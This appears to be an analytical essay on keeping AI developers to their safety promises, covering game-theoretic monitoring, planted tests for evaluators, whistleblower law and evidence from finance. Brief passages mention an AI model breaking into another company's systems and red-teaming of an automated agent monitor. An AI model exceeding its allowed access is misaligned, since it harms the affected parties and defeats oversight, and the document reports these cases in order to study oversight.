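If a reporter's payoff does depend on what it says, others can compare its report with someone else's. Obara describes a folk theorem by Ben-Porath and Kahneman in which at least two players perfectly observe each player's actions. If two observers' reports disagree, the group punishes both observers severely, so neither has a reason to lie.

Aoyagi explains that this method can fail when signals are noisy. A monitor who is sure that everyone complied treats a bad signal as an error and expects the other monitor to report a good one. To avoid a mismatch, the first monitor reports a good signal too.

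The two investors ignored bad signals about a trusted developer for the same reason, so paying evaluators to agree works worst for the developers everyone trusts.

A mismatch also does not reveal who lied. Sugaya points out that if two players send messages that rarely occur together, neither can tell which of them is more suspicious. The players can deter lies by punishing each other, but in AI that could mean dropping a good evaluator because a bad one contradicted it.

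### When talk helps and when it does not

*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) shows that comparing reports can make cooperation possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. In the paper's main example, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1.

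Each player then receives one of two signals. The signals almost always match if both players cooperated, but only half the time if either defected. Each player gets each signal half the time, whatever either player does, so players who see only their own signals learn nothing about each other's behaviour. Without communication, they always defect, no matter how patient they are.

Now suppose the players announce their signals and cooperate for as long as the announcements match. After any mismatch, both defect forever. Defecting raises the chance of a mismatch to one half, and so does cooperating but lying at random about the signal. If honest reports match 98% of the time and the discount factor is 0.9, each player earns an average of about 1.7 per period instead of nothing. They earn less than the full 2 because accidental mismatches eventually end the cooperation.

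The example fits evaluators quite well if "cooperate" means doing careful work. Awaya and Krishna derive their signals from a similar story, in which a player who cooperates gets better information about an unknown fact and a player who defects can only guess. Suppose two evaluators separately answer 20 yes-or-no questions about a model, such as whether it can complete a particular attack. A careful evaluator answers each question correctly 90% of the time, so two careful evaluators agree on 82% of questions on average. They agree on at least 14 of the 20 about 95% of the time, but only about 6% of the time if one of them guesses every answer.

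However, this tests whether the evaluators did their work, not whether the developer kept its promises. It also fails if careless evaluators agree with each other. For example, two evaluators who both repeated the developer's results would agree on every question.

In another of Awaya and Krishna's examples, cooperation is impossible whether or not the players communicate. They reverse the signals, so that the two players' signals nearly always match if both defect and are unrelated otherwise. A player who defects while the other cooperates can then announce a signal at random, and the announcements look exactly as they would if it had cooperated.

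They also calculate how much players can achieve in silence. Let *u* be the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign, and *h* the most that one player's deviation can change the probability of what the others see. Without communication, players cannot sustain an outcome in which someone could gain more than

*u* · 2*h* · *d*² / (1 − *d*)

by deviating. In the example, *u* is 3, *d* is 0.9 and a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so full cooperation requires *h* to be at least about 0.02. If a defection changes the others' signals by less than two percentage points, silence cannot sustain full cooperation, but comparing reports may still do so because two signals together can reveal what neither does alone.

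Secret breaches by AI developers often leave faint traces that look suspicious only when someone puts them together. For example, one employee may know that a safety test ran on Tuesday, and another may know that the tested model was not the one the company released.

### What delayed disclosure buys

Compte shows that players can reduce the losses from deterrence by waiting before they reveal what they saw. In the method Obara describes, players store their signals for many periods and announce them all at the end. A long record allows a better statistical test, so they punish innocent players less often.

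Suppose an evaluator checks a developer every month. Each check looks bad with probability 0.1 if the developer is keeping its promise and 0.5 if it is breaking it. If customers punished the developer after any bad month, they would have a 72% chance of punishing an honest developer within a year. If the evaluator instead waits a year and accuses the developer only after at least four bad months, it has a 2.6% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer and a 93% chance of catching one that broke its promise all year.

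Waiting is less useful against isolated lapses. A developer that breaks its promise in only one month raises its chance of an accusation from 2.6% to 5.4%. Customers could respond with a harsher penalty, but each false accusation would then do more harm.

As with the long reviews described earlier, the developer must not learn during the year how its record looks. Obara explains that this is harder to ensure when the players' signals are correlated, because a player can use its own signals to guess what the others will report.

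Delaying a report is also dangerous if the breach could cause harm in the meantime. An evaluator that finds that a model lacks its promised protections against biological weapons should not wait until December to tell anyone. It could report urgent flaws immediately and publish its overall judgment of the developer's conduct later, although the urgent reports would give the developer some idea of how the review was going.

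### When victims prefer to stay silent

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) uses an example with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, to show why the victim of a broken promise may prefer to hide what happened. Each pair meets from time to time to work together, and either person can shirk. Only the two who meet see what happens, but they can tell the third later, with proof.

Suppose the group permanently excludes anyone who cheats. Ann cheats Bob, and Bob then meets Carol, who does not know about it. Bob has already lost Ann as a partner, so he has less to lose from being excluded himself. If he tells Carol about Ann, Carol will realise this and trust him with less. If he says nothing, Carol will trust him with as much as before, and he can cheat her.

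Ali and Miller prove that permanently excluding a cheat can do no better than having each victim punish the cheat alone. In their model, a person who puts in effort *a* loses *a*² and gives the partner a benefit of *a* + *a*². Suppose two people with no other partners can sustain an effort of 1, and the threat of exclusion could raise this to 1.25 among three people if all of them were honest. Now suppose Ann cheats Bob, who then meets Carol. If Bob tells Carol the truth, the two of them fall back to an effort of 1, which is worth 2 to him over time. If he hides the truth and shirks, he immediately gets 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8, from Carol's effort, so he hides it. Ann can predict this, so the threat of exclusion deters her no more than Bob's own punishment would.

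Temporary exclusion works better. If Bob expects the group to readmit Ann eventually, he wants to be in good standing when she returns, so he is more willing to tell the truth and keep cooperating with Carol. This holds only if the members are patient enough or the group is large enough.

This model best fits rival developers that have promised each other restraint. Suppose one of them learns from a new recruit that another has secretly dropped an agreed safeguard. Instead of exposing the breach, it might do better to keep quiet and drop the safeguard too while the remaining developers still trust it. It might have more reason to speak if the developer that broke the promise were excluded from joint projects for a fixed period and could then return. But the model does not cover a breach so dangerous that the others should never trust that developer again.

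It fits evaluators and most employees less well because they are not developing rival models and have no similar promise to break. Ali and Miller (2022) examine this difference in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*. When buyers pay before sellers deliver, only the sellers can profit from cheating, so buyers can honestly report cheats without losing anyone's trust, even if the punishment is permanent and the buyers have no proof. If both sides act at the same time and both can cheat, the problem from the earlier paper returns.

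An independent evaluator is like a buyer in this market, as long as it has no temptation of its own. But it may be tempted to do less work than it promised or to protect its access, and then someone has to watch it too.

The 2016 paper offers another remedy. If everyone knows when two people met, and the two can prove what happened, their silence looks suspicious, so they have to disclose what happened. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could sign a time-stamped notice before each meeting and send it to a public register. A register of AI evaluations could work similarly, but only if the evaluator could later prove what it found. If it can prove only that the evaluation took place, it and the developer might both prefer to say that everything went well.

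### Testing the evaluator with planted problems

An evaluator that receives the same pay whatever it reports has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to work hard. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for every mismatch, he will invent mismatches. If she pays him for reporting none, he will never report one. If she pays him a fixed wage, he may not bother to check.

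Ann solves this by secretly taking some money out from time to time. On those nights, Bob gets his wage only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights, he gets it only if he reports none. He cannot know which answer will earn his wage unless he does the work.

Rahman works out the payments for a similar case with a supervisor and a worker. Suppose the owner secretly tells the worker to be idle 10% of the time, and checking on the worker costs the supervisor 1. The owner pays the supervisor 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting idleness. A supervisor who checks earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking. A supervisor who always gives the same answer without checking also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher payments would make checking the better choice. The payment for spotting idleness has to be larger if the owner plants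 it less often.

Planted problems also stop monitors from dismissing every bad signal as an error, a difficulty that Aoyagi found. In his solution, a mediator sometimes secretly tells a player to defect, then compares the monitor's report with that instruction. A bad signal is then quite likely to be real, so the monitor reports it.

Airports and police forces already do this. According to Rahman, American airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in.

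AI evaluators are easier to test than many human inspectors, because a developer can train a hidden weakness into a copy of a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. Suppose the developer plants five weaknesses, and a careful evaluator finds each with probability 0.8 while a careless one finds each with probability 0.3. The careful evaluator would find at least three 94% of the time, and the careless one 16%. METR and Redwood tested an automated monitor in a similar way when they attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

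Whether the method works depends on who plants the weaknesses. Rahman warns that it fails if the worker tells the supervisor what the secret instruction was. A developer that wanted a lenient evaluator could likewise tell the evaluator where the weaknesses were, or plant only obvious ones. A government institute or another evaluator would be a safer choice, but it would need access to the model.

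Breaches of promise are also harder to plant than technical flaws. Nobody can easily fake a board meeting at which executives ignore a safety warning. A company could stage a skipped test to see whether its employees report it, but staff who discovered the trick might dismiss the next real breach as an exercise. If an employee told the press about the skipped test, the company would also have created a false alarm about itself.

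### Reports that expose the reporter

A regulator that acts on every report, and only on reports, can reveal who made them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a principal who relies on an informed monitor to decide when to intervene against someone who may be misbehaving. That person can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

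Suppose only one employee knows about a breach, and the developer threatens to end that employee's career if regulators ever investigate. The employee would count losing their career as a loss of 100 and having reported the breach as a gain of 50. If the regulator always investigates after a report and never otherwise, the employee would lose more than they gain by reporting, so they stay silent. The regulator then never investigates, and the developer never has to carry out its threat. OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity also worked without the company carrying it out.

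The remedy is to make the regulator's response less predictable. Suppose it investigates with probability 0.7 after a report and 0.3 without one. The employee faces a 30% risk of retaliation even if they say nothing, and a report adds only 40 percentage points. The expected harm from reporting falls to 40, which is less than 50, so the employee reports. A breach now leads to an investigation 70% of the time instead of never.

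The drawback is that the regulator ignores some true reports and investigates some honest developers. It must keep to this plan even when a report looks convincing, because if it always acted on such reports, the developer could again work out who had spoken. A less predictable response also makes it harder for a developer to justify retaliation to its other staff, who can see that the investigation may have been random.

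AI employees are in a very similar position, since often only a handful of people know about a breach. Random inspections would make it harder to tell which of them had reported it, but would not protect an outside evaluator that publishes under its own name.

The remedy also requires an authority that can start an investigation without a tip. A newspaper cannot publish accusations at random to protect its sources, and an investor will not sell good shares for that purpose. CAISI and the British institute test models with the developer's permission, so neither can inspect the company by surprise. Some laws protect employees in other ways, by forbidding retaliation or letting them report anonymously.

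Random inspections could also help outsiders interpret a lack of complaints. If complaints rose after a regulator introduced the inspections, fear would be the more likely explanation for the earlier silence.

### A record-keeper for people who never meet

Most of an AI company's customers will never meet, so they cannot talk to each other about what they learn. In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described how medieval merchants with the same problem could use a judge who kept records. Their model was inspired by the Champagne fairs, where traders from across Europe did business with people they might never see again.

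The system works as follows:

1. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the other party has any unpaid judgments.
2. If the other party then cheats, the trader can bring a complaint, but only after having paid for that check.
3. The judge hears the case and may order the cheat to pay damages.
4. If the cheat does not pay, the judge records this, and later traders who ask will learn of it and refuse to deal.

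Each step gives someone a reason to do their part. Suppose cheating gains a trader 20, the damages are 25, a complaint costs 5 and future trade is worth 90. The victim complains because the damages are more than the cost of complaining. The cheat pays the damages because losing future trade would be worse. The cheat therefore ends up 5 worse off, and traders can deter cheating without knowing anything about each other except what the judge tells them. A cheat who pays can go on trading.

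The judge might demand bribes from traders by threatening to record false judgments. Milgrom, North and Weingast found that the prospect of future fees can keep the judge honest.

In a large market, it is important to identify who cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that when a few members of a large community always defect, cooperation needs communication and punishments aimed at individuals. Customers who heard only that "some AI company" had broken its promises would not know which company to punish.

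A similar record for AI could list each developer's promises, the evaluations it had agreed to, any confirmed breaches and whether it had fixed them. A hospital choosing a model could consult the record without understanding the tests or knowing any other customer.

But the cheated merchant in the model knows about the fraud and collects the damages. An AI customer usually doesn't know that a developer skipped a test, and an employee who does know receives no damages and may lose their job for complaining. The record-keeper would therefore need reports from people who are not customers, and enough access to check those reports. Merchants at a large fair could also easily find other trading partners, whereas a business that needs the most capable AI model may have only two or three alternatives.

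### How much proof a report should need

Even honest reports will sometimes be wrong, so sanctioners must decide how much evidence to demand. Mistaken punishments weaken deterrence just as the arbitrary government sanctions considered earlier do, and a general formula gives the size of this effect. Let *f* be the probability in each period that sanctioners punish a developer that kept its promise. The punishment is a permanent loss of trust, the same as for a real breach.

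An honest developer earns *v* now and keeps its customers' trust with probability 1 − *f*. The value of its position, *V*, is therefore *v* + *d*(1 − *f*)*V*, which gives

*V* = *v* / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

A breach gains the developer *g* and raises the chance of punishment from *f* to *p*. It does not pay as long as

*d* · (*p* − *f*) · *V* ≥ *g*.

In the basic example, *v* was 10, *d* was 0.9 and *g* was 20. Without false alarms, *V* is 100 and *p* has to be at least 0.22. If *f* is 0.05, *V* falls to about 69 and *p* has to be at least 0.37. The disclosure probability *r* then has to rise from about 0.17 to 0.38, so more than one finding in three must be disclosed instead of about one in six.

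Rearranging the condition gives a simple rule:

*p* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*dv*) + *f*(1 + *g*/*v*).

With these numbers, *p* has to be at least 0.22 + 3*f*, so each additional percentage point of false alarms requires three more points of real detection. If a breach gained the developer 40 instead of 20, *p* would have to be at least 0.44 + 5*f*. False alarms therefore raise the required detection rate more when the developer has more to gain from a breach.

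Suppose two employees are in a position to notice a breach. Each reports a real one with probability 0.6 and mistakenly reports one that did not happen with probability 0.15, independently of the other. Internal documents that prove a breach leak after 15% of real breaches and never otherwise. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how the standard of proof affects deterrence:

| What sanctioners act on | *p* | *f* | *p* needed | Does it deter a breach? |
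|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| Matching reports from both employees | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.29 | Yes |
| A report from one particular employee | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.67 | No |
| A report from either employee | 0.84 | 0.28 | More than 1 | No |

Sanctioners who insist on documents let too many breaches pass. Those who act on any accusation catch most breaches, but they punish honest developers so often that developers have little reason to keep their promises. Requiring two matching reports works here, although it would fail if one employee were only repeating what the other said.

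The same rule shows which evidence is worth acting on. In this example, punishing a developer on an additional kind of evidence strengthens deterrence only if that evidence is more than three times as likely after a breach as without one. A report from just one of the two employees does not meet this threshold, because it is less than twice as likely after a breach. A single alarming resignation in a year at a large company does not meet it either, because such a company is likely to have one even if it behaves well.

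Evidence that is too weak to justify a punishment can still justify an inspection. Suppose a report from either employee leads only to an inspection, which confirms a real breach with probability 0.9 and wrongly finds one with probability 0.02. Sanctioners punish the developer only if the inspection finds a breach. Then *p* is 0.84 × 0.9, or about 0.76, and *f* is 0.28 × 0.02, or about 0.006. This *p* is well above the 0.24 required to deter a breach, even though the employees' reports are no more reliable than before.

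Employees should therefore be able to request an inspection without proof, but customers and investors should want much more than an accusation before they abandon a developer. This assumes that inspections do little harm to honest developers. The inspector also needs the power to demand records, since a developer with something to hide would not volunteer them.

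## Whistleblower protections

Whistleblower laws make it safer for employees to report their suspicions to a regulator by forbidding retaliation for certain reports, called protected disclosures. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector workers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, along with state laws and court decisions.

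Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important of the older laws for AI staff. It protects workers who report a violation of any law to the government or within their company. But it does not cover reports about legal practices, and many of the practices that worry AI researchers are legal.

### What a law has to settle

A whistleblower law has to settle who may report, what they may report and to whom, what happens to an NDA that forbids the report, and what an employee gets if the company retaliates. A gap in one of these provisions can make the others useless. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues,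 2026), an analysis by two nonprofits.

Four texts matter most for AI developers:

- The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains whistleblower rules as well as the duty to publish a safety framework.
- The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bill by three Republican and three Democratic senators, numbered S.1792. The House version is H.R.3460.
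- Section 113 of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is part of a much larger draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.
- The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies to breaches of the AI Act through Article 87 of that act.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Section 113 | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
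| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bill, not law | Discussion draft, not law | In force; covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| Who may report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Same as the Senate bill | Current and former workers, contractors and their staff, job applicants, shareholders |
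| What they may report | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of California's frontier AI law | Violations of federal law; poor responses to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Violations of federal law; perhaps also dangers, through a cross-reference | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
| To which officials | Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Same as the Senate bill | National authorities, EU bodies |
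| Inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To the press or public | No | No | No | Under certain conditions |
| Conflicting NDA | Developer may not make or enforce it | Cannot waive the employee's rights | Same as the Senate bill | No liability if the report was necessary to reveal a breach |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Same as the Senate bill | Full compensation and interim relief, under national law |

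Neither American bill seems close to passing. The Senate bill went to a committee in May 2025, and *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us, lists the House version as in committee too. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that two senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment does not appear to have become law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

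The Great American AI Act never got beyond a draft. In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its strongest whistleblower protection to employees who report broken safety promises. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework violates the law, so an employee who reports the failure to the Attorney General makes a protected disclosure. No other American law comes as close to protecting such reports, although SB 53 may not cover promises that a developer makes in a separate, voluntary document.

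The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections is the definition of a "covered employee," someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An earlier version described by LawAI also covered contractors. The final text excludes them, and probably also excludes an engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague has switched off a safeguard.

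That engineer still has some protection, because SB 53 preserves other employees' right under section 1102.5 to report violations, including breaches of a framework. The narrow definition therefore matters most when a danger involves no violation. Only covered employees may report such a danger, and it must result from a "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

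LawAI criticised the earlier draft with the example of a model that offers excellent advice on using conventional explosives in terrorist attacks. The final list does not include explosives either.

SB 53 protects covered employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over them, or other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect employees who speak to the public, although some summaries suggest that it does. Those summaries may be confusing this protection with a separate rule that lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office is not among the permitted recipients for a covered employee's warning about a danger that breaks no law.

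SB 53 is stricter on NDAs than the federal proposals. It bars a developer from even making a rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from sending a protected report. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so secrecy terms in a defence contract might override it.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them. This would make it harder for executives to claim they did not know about a problem.

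If a company retaliates, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, which could matter more to an employee on a work visa than money several years later.

### What the federal proposals would add

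The Senate bill covers far more people than SB 53 and does not require a danger to threaten 50 lives. But it protects a report about a danger that breaks no law only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could cite almost any response as a defence. They recommend deleting the phrase. The decades-old standard for federal civil servants requires only a substantial and specific danger.

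The bill also protects reports about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would probably have covered the memo about weak security that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's board, but not the document he shared with outside researchers.

Section 113 copies much of the Senate bill but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. The section also protects disclosures "under paragraphs (8) and (9)" of the civil service law, and paragraph 8 covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court might read this as giving private AI workers the same right, or might decide that only civil servants can make such disclosures. Employees therefore could not be sure they were protected when reporting a danger that involved no breach of federal law.

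Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to every industry. But if the ban removed parts of SB 53's framework rules, employees could no longer report a breach of those parts as a violation. The draft's own transparency and audit rules would replace some of those parts.

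Both proposals offer double back pay, which may cover only a small part of an engineer's loss if courts exclude unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose a dismissed engineer loses one year's cash pay of $280,000 and unvested shares worth $1.5 million. If a court counts only the cash, double back pay comes to $560,000, or 31% of the loss, and a 50% chance of winning lowers the expected recovery to about 16%. If the court also counts the shares, double back pay comes to $3.56 million, and the expected recovery at the same odds equals the whole loss. Case law on whether back pay includes unvested equity is unsettled, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to include it explicitly.

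They also want the law to treat withdrawing a visa sponsorship as retaliation, and to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. California already has such a presumption for reports under section 1102.5.

### What EU law protects

The EU directive protects a person who reports a breach of EU law if they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. A breach includes conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a practice that breaks no American law may still breach EU law.

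The directive also allows public disclosure in some circumstances. An employee who has reported a breach to the authorities may go to the press if the authorities take no appropriate action, normally within three months, or six in complicated cases. An employee may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it properly, for example because of collusion with the company.

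If a company punishes an employee who made a protected report, it has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The employee is not liable for breaking an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the reported breach.

But most frontier developers employ most of their staff in the United States. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so it probably would not help an engineer in San Francisco whose Californian employer fired them for writing to the European Commission's AI Office. It is more useful to staff in European offices, such as those in Paris or Dublin.

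### Three people who know something

Suppose a safety employee in California learns that the company gives an unreleased model wide access to its systems without monitoring it. No law or published promise forbids this. SB 53 protects a report to the Attorney General only if the employee reasonably believes the practice creates a catastrophic danger. A belief that the model might break into one other company, as OpenAI's model did with Hugging Face, might not meet that standard.

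The Senate bill would protect the same report if the danger was substantial and specific and the company had not responded properly. Section 113 might protect it, depending on the cross-reference. An employee in an EU office could argue that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk as the AI Act requires.

Suppose an evaluator at a nonprofit tests a model under an NDA and finds that the developer skipped a test its framework requires. The evaluator does not work for the developer, so SB 53's whistleblower rules do not apply. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the Senate bill would not protect the evaluator from the developer either, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. The bill might stop the nonprofit from firing the evaluator for contacting a regulator, but not the developer from cutting off the nonprofit's access. They suggest protecting anyone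 who has access to non-public AI systems or safety information under a written agreement, including organisations.

The two federal proposals would better protect an individual consultant whom the developer pays directly, because both cover independent contractors. Lau and colleagues describe California's new system for certifying evaluators and registering auditors. This system may make evaluators more credible, but certification alone does not protect their access.

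EU law gives evaluators the most protection. It covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, as well as organisations connected to the person who reports. Cancelling a service contract can count as retaliation. Evaluators worry most that a developer will not invite them back for its next model, and that would be harder to challenge.

Finally, suppose an employee wants to tell a newspaper that executives overruled a safety warning. None of the three American texts would protect that disclosure, even if the employee had already told the Attorney General and nothing had happened. They also would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo when he told the New York Times about the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. An employee in the EU might be protected, but only if the disclosure concerned a breach of EU law and met one of the conditions for going public.

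The federal proposals would give employees an indirect way to make their concerns public. They would protect reports to any member of Congress, and the Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing. A sympathetic member could therefore disclose a private report at a hearing without exposing the employee to a claim for breaking the NDA. The employee would have to rely on that member to understand the evidence and keep the employee's name confidential.

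### Why laws favour reports to officials

A company can more easily accept a report to an official than one to the press, because the official can keep the company's secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to the press. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring those rivals' staff, and might help criminals or foreign governments copy dangerous capabilities.

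Officials can also check a report before anyone else acts on it. In the earlier inspection example, this checking made even two unreliable employees a good deterrent.

US law offers private-sector employees very little protection for disclosing information directly to the public. Civil servants have some, although Gitau and colleagues describe such protection as unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. For AI, Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise under which employees could go public, except with classified information, if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

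The preference for reports to officials weakens any sanction that depends on the public, because customers cannot leave a developer, and recruits cannot turn down its jobs, over a report they have not seen. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities or state agencies, but the public gets only an annual report with anonymised totals.

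SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to punish a developer on its own. A lawsuit would do more damage because it would make the accusation public. Each investor would also know that the others had seen it, which investors need in order to act together. But the Attorney General cannot sue over a danger that breaks no law, so a report about such a danger may never reach the public.

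### The securities rule and OpenAI's agreements

American securities law deals with NDAs more directly than the federal AI proposals do. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA.

The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent. In the SEC's first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without approval from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from speaking. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private company, paid $225,000 over its severance agreements, and in 2024 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million over agreements with clients.

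In July 2024 the Washington Post published a letter in which whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so, and that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They wanted the SEC to examine every NDA and make OpenAI tell past and present staff about their rights. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

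Rule 21F-17 addresses a gap in the federal proposals. Under those proposals, employees could not sign away their rights, but a company could still give them an intimidating NDA and rely on them not knowing that part of it was void. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding a version of the rule to the Senate bill.

The rule protects only reports about securities violations, which might include misleading investors about a safety test but do not include skipping one. Staff at Anthropic, which is now listed, can therefore report false safety claims to the SEC if those claims would matter to shareholders, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects them. Some breaches of safety promises would qualify, especially if the company had repeated the promise in its filings, but a quiet breach that no investor document mentioned might not.

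### What finance shows about whistleblowers

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who exposes corporate fraud in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, mostly from shareholder lawsuits, and traced each one to the person or organisation that first brought it to light. Leaving aside cases that the companies' own managers or boards revealed, the shares were:

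| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than companies' auditors or the agency that policed the companies. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

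Rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of health care frauds and 14% of frauds in other industries, though the comparison involves few health care cases and the industries differ in other ways. The researchers also found no rise in the share of frauds exposed by employees after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them job protection in 2002, which suggests that protection without a reward may not be enough.

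Rewarding whistleblowers may deter fraud as well as expose it. In 2011 the SEC began paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether this deterred accounting fraud in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some companies already faced a similar threat because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. Berger and Lee compared them with companies for which the threat was new, and estimated that the federal programme reduced the likelihood of fraud in the second group by 12–22% relative to the first.

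In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis studied several large whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and examined how spending changed on the treatments involved. The cases settled for $1.9 billion and led to savings of nearly $19 billion, so most of the benefit came from stopping fraud rather than recovering money.

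*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light, even with these programmes. To work out how much normally goes unnoticed, the paper uses former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, who came under unusually close scrutiny after its collapse in 2002. Catching and punishing a third of breaches would be enough to deter them in the basic AI example. But finance reached that detection rate with compulsory audits and a regulator that can demand documents.

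None of the four AI regimes offers whistleblowers a reward, and there is also no obvious way to fund one. Ten to thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000–300,000, at most about half a year's pay for the Anthropic engineer in the earlier example. Rewards on the scale of the SEC's would require much larger penalties.

### False reports, trade secrets and trust

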